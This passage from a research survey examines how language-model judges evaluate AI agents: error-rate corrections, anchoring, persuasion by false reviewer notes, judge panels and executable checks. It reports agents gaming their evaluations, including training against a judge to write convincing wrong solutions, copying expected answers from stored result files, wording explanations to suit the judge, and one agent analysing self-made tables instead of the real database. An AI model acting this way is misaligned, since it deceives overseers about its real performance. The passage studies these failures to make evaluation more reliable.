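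The theorem's factor-of-two limit doesn't cover a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the agent, such as the one in the 100-run example, which is right 88% of the time about an agent that succeeds half the time. It also may not apply when checking a task is much easier than doing it. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the agent, the limit on savings rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 8. But as agents improve, judges have to improve too to stay useful. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, the factor-of-two limit applies even to a judge that is wrong about only 5% of runs.

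Halving the number of labels is still worthwhile if each one takes an expert an hour. But if evaluating a strong agent would otherwise take hundreds of labels, it still takes hundreds with such a judge.

### Error rates known only within bounds

The methods so far avoid bias, which can make the estimate very uncertain when there are few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) allows a little bias to reduce this uncertainty.

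Their method estimates the success rate and the judge's two error rates together by choosing the three values that make all the data most probable, including the runs with only a verdict. With few labels, the estimated error rates can be implausible, so the researchers restrict each error rate to a range calculated from the labelled runs. For example, if the judge passed 1 of 5 labelled failures, their default range for the false-pass rate is about 11% to 48%. If it passed 10 of 50, the range narrows to about 15% to 28%.

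The tests covered a classifier of toxic comments and a chatbot that sometimes gave unsafe answers, but no agents. The mean squared error of the estimates, which combines bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than with competing methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating the error rates separately for each group lowered this error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

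If the true error rate lies outside the range, the estimate can stay biased however many verdicts the developer adds. Shen and colleagues prove this for a simplified version in which the developer fixes each error rate at a single value. They also find that when failures are rare, a mistake about the false-fail rate distorts the estimate most. Suppose 2% of an agent's runs fail, and the judge catches 80% of those but also wrongly fails 4% of the good runs. The judge then fails 5.5% of all runs. If the developer believes the false-fail rate is 3%, the simple correction formula gives a failure rate of 3.3%, over 60% too high. The mistake of one percentage point has this large an effect because it applies to the 98% of runs that are good.

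### When the agent changes

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) examined whether a judge's error rates can be measured once and used for every later version of an agent. The study used 35 publicly released coding agents that had each attempted the same 250 software problems. Tests determined whether each agent's patch, the proposed change to the code, had solved the problem. Three judge models saw only the problem and the patch. Li planned to use a fourth, but its provider stopped returning verdicts partway through.

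The judges' error rates varied widely from agent to agent. GPT-6 Sol passed 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's. Agents fail on different problems, which explains some of this variation, but a large difference remained when Li compared failures on the same problem. All three judges passed more of the stronger agents' failures. On comparable problems, the false-pass rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the other half.

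A later check on eight configurations of a different coding agent found the same pattern. But it used the same 250 problems, so it doesn't show that the pattern extends to other tasks.

The agents' claims about their own work can't explain this, because the judges saw only the patches. In a separate randomised experiment, adding the agent's closing message did not measurably raise the average false-pass rate. Perhaps stronger agents write incorrect patches that look more like correct ones, but Li's comparison can't establish the cause.

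It also can't rule out that some of the tests were wrong. Another model reviewed a sample of patches that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted, and it disagreed with the test results for 23% of them. The disagreement rate was no higher for stronger agents' patches, so test errors probably don't explain the pattern, but no human has checked this yet.

These differences make it risky to reuse old error rates. Suppose a judge passes 66% of an old version's failures and 87% of its successes, which is close to GPT-5 mini's typical performance in the study. If the old version succeeds half the time, the judge passes 76.5% of its runs. The new version also succeeds half the time, but its failures are more convincing, so the judge passes 76% of them and still passes 87% of the successes. The new version's measured rate is therefore 81.5%, 5 percentage points above the old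 one's. If the developer corrects this figure with the old error rates, it becomes (0.815 − 0.66)/0.21, or about 74%. The new version now seems 24 points better than the old one, although both succeed half the time.

Li found errors of about this size. For 20 pairs of old and new versions, the judges' raw verdicts misstated the difference in success rates by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's rate with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 combinations of judge and version pair. Part of the increase comes from sampling noise, which the correction also magnifies. But in simulations where the judge's errors did not depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the error by only 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

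The same thing can happen when a developer compares two different models using one calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives an example with biology questions, where the judge's Youden's index was near zero for one model and much higher for the other. Several correction methods then confidently ranked the worse model first. The paper recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model.

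Using the raw verdicts isn't safe either. In 8 of Li's 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts alone seemed to establish an improvement that the tests could not confirm. In one case, the new version scored 0.4 points lower than the old one on the tests, although two judges rated it 8.0 and 9.6 points higher.

The most striking error came from a customer-service benchmark with two older agents. In the retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's according to the database, but 17.8 points above it according to the judge, GPT-6 Sol. The company policy forbids agents from calling a tool and messaging the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The judge cited the rule in nearly a third of its explanations for failing Claude's successful runs.

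Whether the judge was wrong here depends on what the developer wants. The database check doesn't test whether the rule was followed, so correcting the judge's pass rate to match it would hide the violations. If the company cares about the rule, the labels should reflect whether it was followed. Statistical methods can't be used to make this choice, because they all treat the labels as the truth.

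### Labelling the new version

Li recommends taking a random sample of tasks, finding the true outcomes for both versions on each task, and using PPI++ to estimate the difference between the versions. This method remains valid even if the judge treats the two versions differently. Confidence intervals tend to be too narrow with very small samples, so Li suggests a rough minimum of 40 tasks.

The judge saves very little work when comparing two versions of an agent. With 80 labelled coding tasks, using its verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by about 5%, from 14.9 to 14.2 points. The two versions usually succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the few tasks where they differ help show which is better. The judge's verdicts on the difference between versions typically had a correlation of 0.21 with the true difference, compared with 0.31 for a single version's outcomes.

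Li gives an example of how many labels this requires. Suppose two versions differ by 5 percentage points in success rate and have different outcomes on a quarter of the tasks. A developer with a pool of 300 tasks would have to label about 217 of them without a judge, or 202 with one, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The judge is more useful for deciding which comparisons are worth this much labeling.

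### When the agent has trained against the judge

Training against the judge can change its error rates even more than a new release does. In the earlier training example, the measured success rate rose to 84% while the true rate stayed at 50%. Correcting the measured rate with the error rates from before training gives (0.84 − 0.20)/0.76, which is also 84%. The corrected figure is still 34 points too high, and the developer might be reassured that it matches the raw one.

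With fresh labels, the developer would find that the false-pass rate is now 72%. The formula then gives (0.84 − 0.72)/0.24, or 50%, which is correct. But Youden's index has fallen from 0.76 to 0.24, so the correction magnifies errors about three times as much as before. The correlation between verdicts and outcomes has fallen from 0.77 to 0.33. Each label combined with the judge's verdicts now provides as much information as at most 1.12 labels alone, down from about 2.5. The developer can still measure the agent, but almost all of the information comes from the labels.

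Applying the formula to the rewards would not prevent this. The developer would subtract f from each verdict and divide by the index, but GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, normalizes scores within each group, which cancels both steps. A false booking claim that passes would get the same normalized score as before, and so would a real booking. To change what the agent learns, the developer has to change the verdicts on individual runs.

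## Does giving the judge more evidence anchor its verdicts?

Giving the judge more evidence about what happened can change its verdicts on individual runs. In the earlier notation, this adds information about the outcome w(t) to the judge's view v(t). But a judge that is given the deciding fact can still base its verdict on something else, such as how convincing the agent sounds.

### Answering before judging

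A judge can produce some of the evidence itself by doing the task. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that solved school maths problems and judged its own solutions without an answer key. Zhou stopped the model from reasoning at length when it wrote solutions, which kept its accuracy at about 20% and left the judge many mistakes to catch. After the model was trained on the judge's verdicts, its accuracy was still 20%, but the share of its solutions that the judge passed had risen from 72% to 94%.

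A judge told to solve each problem independently, and to reject a solution when uncertain, still passed 72% of the wrong solutions. Zhou then left the solution in view but made the judge write down its own answer first, and passed the solution only if the two answers matched. The false-pass rate fell to 1.2%. These figures come from a sample of 128 problems, so 1.2% is probably a single wrong solution. But on the full set of 1,319 problems, a judge that answered without seeing the solution had about the same false-pass rate, and it passed 97% of the correct solutions.

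Zhou attributes the missed errors to anchoring, where a proposed answer pulls the judge's own estimate towards it. The judge could have caught these errors, since it solved 93% of the problems when it answered them itself.

However, Zhou changed more than the order of the steps. A judge told to check the solution independently still chose its own score, while for a judge that committed to an answer, the comparison of answers determined the score. In a repeat with a different model in training, the judge that solved the problems could write up to 2,048 tokens, versus 256 for the judge that only scored solutions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the matching rule or from the extra tokens available for reasoning.

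### What the judge's own ability limits

Zhou derives two limits that are easy to confuse. One depends on the agent. By the earlier formula, the measured success rate exceeds the true rate p by

(1 − p)f − pm,

which is never more than 1 − p. A judge can overstate the success of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time by up to 80 percentage points, and Zhou's judge came close, at 74. It can't overstate the success of a 90% agent by more than 10 points. This holds for any judge.

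The other limit depends on the judge, and it applies only if the judge answers independently and passes only exact matches. Such a judge passes a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so

f ≤ 1 − a,

where a is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the agent got wrong. With an accuracy of 93%, the false-pass rate can't exceed 7%. The judge that committed to an answer stayed well below this. The judge that Zhou merely told to solve the problems was ten times above it, which suggests that it wasn't really answering independently.

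The accuracy in this formula can be much lower than the judge's overall accuracy, because agents tend to fail on hard problems. Suppose the judge solves 95% of all tasks, and the agent fails only on the hardest 10%. If the tasks the judge fails are all among that 10%, it solves half of the tasks that the agent got wrong. The limit on its false-pass rate is then 50%, rather than the 5% that its overall accuracy would imply.

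If the judge can't solve the task at all, the limit is 100% and gives no protection. The judge will also reject good work, since its own wrong answer won't match a correct one. Zhou found a related effect with programming problems, where judges chose the best of 16 programs and hidden tests showed whether the chosen program worked. Programs have no single answer to match, so the judges sketched their own algorithm before scoring. Sketching reduced the overstatement of success from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. The overstatement rose from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, which got most of its own solutions wrong.

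Having the judge commit first thus works best when the judge is better at the task than the agent. Zhou created this advantage by restricting the agent's reasoning. Committing first is less useful when the agent is as capable as the judge, and Dorner and colleagues found that a judge also saves few labels in that case.

Zhou also used the judge's independent answers as the training reward. None of about 380 wrong solutions passed, and the model no longer learned to write convincing errors, but its maths accuracy stayed roughly the same.

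### Adding more judges

A developer might instead ask several judges and pass a solution only if they all accept it. Zhou tried this with judges from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. In one training run, the share of wrong solutions that the panel passed rose from 44% before training to 55% after. Averaged over three runs, the share after training was 65%.

The panel does poorly partly because its members are lenient. In the run where the panel ended up passing 55% of the wrong solutions, the three judges separately passed 91%, 57% and 92% of them. Even if their errors had been unrelated, all three would have passed the same wrong solution 47% of the time. Their errors were related, so the panel did hardly better than its strictest member.

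Zhou gives a general reason for this. Suppose each judge is more likely to pass a wrong answer when the answer is more plausible. Then a more plausible wrong answer is at least as likely to pass under a majority vote, unanimity, or any other rule in which an extra vote to pass never turns a pass into a fail. An agent that learns to write sufficiently plausible errors will get them past all such rules. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong solutions the panel passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share passed by a larger judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

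*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that a panel of six judges was no better than its best member at assessing agents' tool calls. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with a rule-based program's scores, the panel scored 79.5 on hard tasks and the best single judge scored 79.8.

### Reference material that the agent never sees

If the judge can't solve the task, the developer can give it the answer or a document that contains it. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) did this for scientific questions in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They used a language model to turn technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. During training, the policy received only the question, while the judge also received the passage and the rubric. The judge could therefore check claims against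 a passage that the policy couldn't copy from.

The reward is the number of points awarded divided by the number available. If three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer earns 5, 1 and 0, its reward is 0.6. This partial credit helps GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, distinguish better attempts from worse ones even when none is fully correct.

Splitting the score into criteria can also reduce random errors. With M equally weighted criteria and independent errors of the same size, the variance of the total error is 1/M of the variance for a single score. But splitting doesn't remove an error that affects every criterion. If a judge adds a tenth of the available points on each criterion whenever an answer sounds confident, the total rises by a tenth of the available points, however many criteria there are.

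On new questions, the model earned 26.1% of rubric points before training and 71.7% after. Fine-tuning it on example answers gave 41.8%. But the same judge model provided both the training reward and the final scores, and Bhattarai and colleagues did not check its scores against those of people or another judge. They acknowledge that the trained model may have learned to exploit that judge.

Four public tests with answer keys provide better evidence. The model gained an average of 5.1 percentage points on them, mostly from two sets of difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 25.2% to 33.9% and from 24.2% to 32.3%. The original model scored no better on these two sets than guessing among four options, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected form. The experiment also had only one training run and no comparison with a judge that had the rubric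 but not the passage. It shows that training with this reward can help, but not how much the hidden passage contributed.

Verma and colleagues compared judges with and without reference material. Agents had to plan a series of tool calls, and judges scored each plan on its choice of tools, their arguments, their order and whether they covered the request. Seeing the correct series of calls brought some judges closer to the scores a program gave the plans, but moved GPT-5.4 away by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9. The effect was mostly in the scores for order. Verma and colleagues think these judges relied too heavily on the reference and penalised plans that used a different order but would have worked just as well.

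This explanation is plausible, but the scores don't establish it, because the program also marks a plan by comparing it with the reference. Suppose two of a plan's five calls are swapped. The program gives the plan 3/5, or 0.6, for order. A judge that overlooks the swap and gives 1 differs from the program by 0.4, while a judge that gives 0 differs by 0.6. The second judge gets a worse agreement score because it is harsher than the program, whether or not the swap matters.

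Verma and colleagues also gave judges a wrong reference, the correct calls for an unrelated task. On one agent's hard tasks, Gemini's agreement score was 78.9 with either the right or the wrong reference, and 84.6 with none. They interpret this as anchoring, but it seems more likely that having any reference made Gemini stricter, whatever the reference contained. If Gemini had graded plans against the calls for another task, it would have failed nearly all of them and its agreement would have fallen much further. The prompt without a reference also made full marks the default, which may explain part of the difference. In either case, Gemini's scores on these tasks hardly depended on whether the reference was correct.

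A reference can also mislead a judge when a task has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked a judge to find false sentences in news summaries. With the original article, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When they added a correct summary written by a person as a reference, this rose to 70%. Two good summaries can include different facts, so the judge probably treated true sentences as unsupported when the reference left them out.

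The reference answer helped on questions with a single correct answer. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of correct items it accepts, so chance is 50%. The judge scored 92% with the reference answer, 85% with the source passage, and 65% with neither. A judge of flight bookings could therefore use the customer's confirmed flight number as a reference. A sample itinerary would be risky if several flights suited the customer, because it could lead the judge to fail a run like the one in which Opus 4.5 found a better option than the expected solution.

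### Letting the judge investigate

A developer can also give the judge tools to query a database, open files or run code. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges trust what they find with such tools when someone has told them otherwise.

The experiment covered four judges and five sets of tasks, including database changes, file organisation and software repairs. Each judge investigated each run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then investigated the same run three more times, with a note in its instructions that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. For example, a judge that had passed the run would read that the agent had left some requirements unmet. Automatic checks determined whether each run had actually succeeded.

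The main measure was the harmful flip rate, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after the note was added. It was 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24% for Qwen3-235B, 28% for GPT-OSS-120B and 38% for Claude Opus 4.7. Across combinations of judge and task set, it ranged from 3% to 77%, though the highest figure comes from only 47 runs. Opus was the most accurate judge without the note, at 76%, but its accuracy fell to 47%, the lowest of the four, when a note was added against every correct verdict.

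Some judges disregarded facts they had already confirmed. In one run, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Opening the database showed all 200, and without the note the judge passed the run. With the note, it checked the database again, found the same 200 records, and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it failed the run out of deference to the expert.

On four of the five task sets, judges were more easily persuaded to fail good work than to pass bad work. Still, judges given notes that the work had succeeded changed 5% to 36% of their correct fail verdicts to passes, depending on the task set. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead created and analysed small tables of its own, with 12 rows. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness.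 Given a note that the work was complete, it made 11 calls and never counted the rows in the real tables. It noticed that the agent seemed to have made up the data, but called this a minor concern and gave the work 95.

### Did more investigation help?

Harmful flips weren't consistently less common when judges investigated more. Brown and colleagues found that they were somewhat more common when the two Claude judges took more steps (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), but less common when the other two judges did (−0.27 and −0.12). These correlations don't show that longer investigations cause errors, because the number of steps wasn't randomly assigned and an ambiguous run could lead to both a longer investigation and a less stable verdict.

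Brown and colleagues also had a panel of three models compare the investigations with and without the note. The panel found that the judge had reached the right conclusion and then overridden it in 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's. The other two judges more often stopped early or invented evidence. These labels are themselves model verdicts, with the usual weakness, and Opus had the deciding vote when the panel split three ways.

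It can be reasonable to defer to an expert. If a judge is right 75% of the time, an expert is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the expert is right in three out of four disagreements. The judge also had no information showing that the experimenters had written the note to contradict it. But deferring is much harder to justify when the judge has checked the deciding fact, as in the migration, where it could count the 200 records itself. A weaker note, from someone who claimed only to have skimmed the run and thought the agent might not have finished, still reversed 11% of correct verdicts on average.

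In a separate test with Sonnet as the judge, it had to mark which types of error a run contained. It marked far more of the errors named in a note when the note stated that they were present than when the note asked it to check for them. Developers who pass on a reviewer's comments could therefore phrase them as questions, though this reduced the effect without removing it.

Brown and colleagues tried four safeguards on Sonnet. The table also includes helpful flips, in which the note led the judge to change a wrong verdict to the right one.

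| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Written guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second model pass to review fail verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning worked best, but it also removed more than half of the helpful corrections. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often earlier reviews are right. If they come from a careful person, ignoring them may cause more errors than it prevents. The warning may also work less well in practice, because Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of misleading note the judge would see.

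### Designing the judge's view

Extra information can make verdicts worse, so a developer has to choose what to show the judge. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho compared "blind" judges, which saw only a piece of text, with "informed" judges, which also saw the material the text was supposed to follow, such as a source document or an instruction.

In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. It flagged the reply when it was also given the passages, one of which included a price per square foot.

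A better model didn't make up for missing evidence. On 1,100 claims from documents, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 57–59% without the document and 78–80% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but did far worse without the document than the cheapest did with it.

When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% for the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.4 to 3.7 per error-free answer. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced them to 2.9.

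A short excerpt could be riskier for judging agents. If it contains only the records closest to the agent's claims, it may omit actions the agent didn't mention. For example, if an agent books the right flight but accidentally cancels another without mentioning it, the excerpt could leave out the cancellation. Kumar and colleagues did not test this kind of task, so their 11% is not a safe guide to how much of an agent's record to keep.

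Giving the judge the right source matters much more. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the source with a passage from another question, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source. It also found more of the real errors, 76% instead of 61%, because it flagged more text overall. Mixing the right source with ten irrelevant documents did less harm, reducing the share of errors found by at most 5 percentage points.

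The researchers set numerical thresholds for their theory's predictions in advance. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met their thresholds, so the researchers' measurements deserve more weight than their theory.

Blind judges can also make an agent's work worse if the agent acts on their complaints. Kumar and colleagues had models revise responses to instructions on things like length and format, which a program could check.

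| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| None, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Complaints from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| Exact list of failures from the checking program | 90% |

The original responses met 84% of the requirements. Feedback from the blind judge led the models to break 331 requirements they had already met and fix 90 they had not. A judge of a real system would normally see the user's request, so Kumar and colleagues also tried hiding only the detailed requirements, as if they were in a system prompt. Feedback from this judge still reduced the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

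The informed judge avoided this harm, but its complaints were hardly more useful than simply telling the model to revise. In a related experiment on a subset of the responses, it wrongly complained about roughly half of the requirements that the responses had met, even though it could read every requirement.

### Making the verdict depend on the evidence

A developer can confirm that a judge has access to evidence by looking at its input. To find out whether the verdict depends on that evidence, the developer needs an intervention test of the kind described earlier.

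Zhou's matching rule enforces this dependence. Once the judge has written that the answer is 41, it can't pass a solution that gives 31, however well the solution reads. The evidence checklist that Brown and colleagues tried reduced harmful flips only from 18% to 16%, even though the judge had to cite something it had observed for every criterion.

One difference is that a criterion can leave room for interpretation, unlike a check on whether a number matches. In one of Brown and colleagues' runs, an agent had to sort files into folders, and the judge was given a false note saying the agent had failed. The judge confirmed that all 21 files were in the new folders and described some placements as debatable but mostly reasonable, yet it marked the sorting requirement as unmet. A checklist doesn't prevent this, because the judge still decides whether its observations satisfy each item.

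For the flight booking, a developer could apply Zhou's rule by having the judge look up the reservation and record the flight number, date and status before it sees the agent's closing message or any reviewer's note. A fixed rule would then compare this record with the customer's request. For the shared lake, the judge would calculate the sustainable catch from the stock, the number of boats and the growth rate before it reads an agent's reasons for wanting 12 tons. Neither Zhou nor Brown and colleagues tested this procedure for agents, but it would give a persuasive message less chance to change the verdict.

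The check would still depend on the judge looking in the right place. In the employee database, a judge that counted the rows in the agent's own table would record 12, which would match an analysis of 12 employees.

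## Can automatic checks of the result take over from the judge?

In the booking procedure just described, the judge looks up the reservation and a fixed rule compares it with the customer's request. A program can often do the lookup as well, which makes the procedure an executable check. In the earlier notation, a judge has only the view v(t), while a check reads part of the outcome w(t). An agent can't change the result of a database comparison by being persuasive, although the comparison may still pass a failed run for other reasons.

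Two well-known benchmarks use checks of this kind. tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark that Im used, likewise compares the final database with the one a reference solution would produce, and searches the agent's replies for required information. SWE-bench takes software problems from real projects and tests the agent's patch. It checks that tests that failed because of the problem now pass, and that tests that passed before the patch still do, to catch new faults.

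### Replacing or overruling the judge

A developer can drop the judge if an automatic check covers everything that matters, but often the check covers only part of it. For example, a refund agent has to refund the right amount, which a program can check, and explain the decision clearly, which is harder to check with a program. In such cases, the developer can use both the check and the judge, and count a run as successful only if it passes both.

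In the earlier example of 100 runs, the judge passed 48 of the 50 successes and 10 of the 50 failures. Suppose an automatic check passes 45 of the successes and 5 of the failures. If its errors are unrelated to the judge's, about 43 successes and one failure pass both. Letting the check veto the judge's passes therefore removes nine of the ten false passes but rejects about five more good runs. Zhou's panels of judges gained much less from requiring unanimity, because their errors were related. A database comparison doesn't depend on how plausible the work sounds, so its errors are less likely to coincide with the judge's.

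### Rewarding plans that help

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, use an automatic check to decide how much a judge's rating should count. They train a planner, a model that writes out the reasoning for a maths or coding problem. The executor, a second model with fixed weights, uses the problem and the plan to produce an answer or a program, which the check marks right or wrong. A separate reward model rates the plan. It was trained on 6,000 groups of plans, each with one good plan and several with planted flaws. A language model had scored these plans against a rubric.

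The executor also attempts the problem without the plan. The uplift u is its success rate with the plan minus its success rate without it. If V is 1 when the result passes the check and 0 when it fails, and s is the plan's rating from 0 to 1, the reward is

R = 0.5·V + 0.5·s·u.

Suppose a plan has a rating of 0.9, and the executor succeeds in three out of three attempts with it and one out of three without it. The uplift is 2/3, so the reward is 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.8. If the executor also succeeds every time without the plan, the uplift is 0 and the reward is 0.5, whatever the plan's rating. When a plan makes the executor do worse, a higher rating lowers the reward further, so a misleading plan earns the planner less if it is polished than if it is clumsy. In effect, the reward includes a small intervention test, because it compares the executor's results with and without the plan.

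With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the system solved 50.5% of coding problems before training, 52.3% after training on check results alone, and 54.9% after training on the full reward. On maths problems the figures were 46.5%, 64.7% and 69.2%. Han and colleagues also tried two other models, and with both, the full reward beat check results alone on every benchmark, though sometimes by less than a percentage point.

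They then removed the uplift, so a good rating earned reward whether or not the plan helped. A failed attempt with a perfectly rated plan now earned 0.5, the same as a successful attempt with a plan rated 0. The coding score fell from 54.9% with the full reward to 51.6%, slightly below training on the check alone. The gap with check-only training is too small to mean much, since increasing the number of executor comparisons from three to five lowered the full method's score to 53.2%. The 3.3-point drop from the full reward is better evidence that the uplift matters.

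The method needs an automatic check, because without one there is no success rate from which to calculate the uplift. It can stop a judge from rewarding plans that only look good, but it doesn't help with a market survey that no program can grade.

### A report from production

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues for the veto, drawing on several months of running automatic prompt optimisation at work. In these loops, a judge scored an agent's answers, and an optimiser, another language model, rewrote the agent's instructions to raise the score. Some loops instead rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to reference scores. The model weights never changed. Wahi used ten test suites, nine on contracts and compliance and one on code quality.

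This is one practitioner's account. All the models came from one family, most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. The systems are internal, so nobody else can reproduce the numbers. The account is useful mostly for its detailed examples of what went wrong.

Wahi counts eleven types of failure, though the catalogue has twelve entries, and groups them into four classes.

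| Class | Failures |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | High scores for tidy but faulty code; trivial errors treated as worse than serious ones; correct explanations failed over their wording; scores chosen before the reasoning |
| Scoring software | A default score that favoured a broken prompt; a crash on correct answers in a new format; an overlap rule that failed correct quotations |
| Wrong labels | Violations labelled as compliant; a test case with an absurd expected answer |
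| Reward hacking | Answers copied from stored results; explanations worded to suit the judge; a judge prompt that fitted only its small tuning sample |

Some of the judge's mistakes came from poor judgment rather than oversight. It gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that silently discarded every error, and praised this as defensive programming. In another case, an agent flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal in a contract, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon.

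Ordinary software caused some of the strangest results. While tuning the judge of code quality, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no scores, so the scoring program filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real scores were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the broken prompt. In another case, a bug labelled some contract violations as compliant. When the agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, the judge marked it wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

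Agents with access to old result files copied the expected answers and scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases. Without that access, the score was 68.1%. The copying was discovered by accident, because one case wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. The copying agents reported it, though no honest analysis would have led them to that answer.

The clearest example of satisfying the judge instead of the task involved no stored answers. The optimiser found that the judge favoured certain terms, so it made the agent open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but Wahi reports that the agent was no better at finding defects. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because each suite that graded explanations had at most 19 cases, and no single number of cases in that range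 gives both percentages. If both figures come from one suite, they must cover different sets of cases, such as 3 of 13 and 12 of 15.

### Six attempts to fix the judge

Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality judge by changing its prompt. Wahi's percentages correspond to the following numbers of exact matches with the reference scores for 54 code directories.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches (of 54) | Average error |
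|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter score definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasoning before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Rewriting the rubric didn't help, but making the judge write its reasoning before its score did. Wahi concludes that constraints on what a judge can do work better than advice about what it should value. This fits Zhou's results with judges that had to commit to an answer first. But the improvement over the original rubric was only three directories. Engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match their scores had labelled the other 39, so the table mostly measures agreement between two models.

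### Checks first, then the judge

Wahi's proposed design divides the work so that no model can both propose a change and apply it. One model diagnoses the failures and another drafts a small edit to the agent's instructions. A program then rejects the edit if it is too large, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or changes the output format. If the edit passes, a judge, which Wahi calls the Teacher, assesses whether it is general and well written, and can still reject it. The Teacher can't overturn the program's rejections.

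If both accept the edit, a coordinating agent applies it, runs the test suite again, and undoes the edit if the pass rate has fallen. In suites with at least 20 cases, some cases are hidden from the models that diagnose, draft and review edits, and the coordinator sees only the overall pass rate on those cases. Each suite also contains a planted alarm case, modelled on the accidental full stop, that an agent can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. The agents being tested work in an isolated environment with no old results to copy.

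Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, the automatic safeguards intervened 13 times. In six of these cases, the Teacher had approved an edit that lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. This supports Wahi's view that reading an edit is no substitute for running it. Two of the other interventions rejected edits for adding more than one example, although the optimiser's own instructions allowed three.

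The rule for keeping an edit is mechanical, but in the contract suites with free-form answers, it compares pass rates from a language-model judge. An edit that improves only the wording could therefore raise the pass rate and be kept. Sealed cases wouldn't necessarily expose this, since wording that raises the pass rate on visible cases will probably raise it on sealed ones too.

Wahi's best evidence of real improvement comes from a suite of 100 contract cases judged by a model. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the visible cases and by 10.5 points, or 2 of 19 cases, on the sealed ones. The similar gains suggest that the optimiser hadn't memorised the visible cases, but they don't show whether the agent had improved or had learned to suit the judge. To find out, Wahi would need people to grade the agent's output on some of the sealed cases before and after optimisation.

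### Tests that reject good work and pass bad work

An executable check can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that experts had already screened for flaws. OpenAI selected the problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

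OpenAI deliberately audited problems where failures were common, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole set. If the problems outside the audit had no flaws, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were flawed.

Many of the tests were too strict. One imports a function by a name that isn't in the problem description, so a patch that fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails. Other tests checked for fixes that weren't in the description. In one case, the original code change fixed three separate faults and the tests checked for all three, but the description given to the agent mentioned only one.

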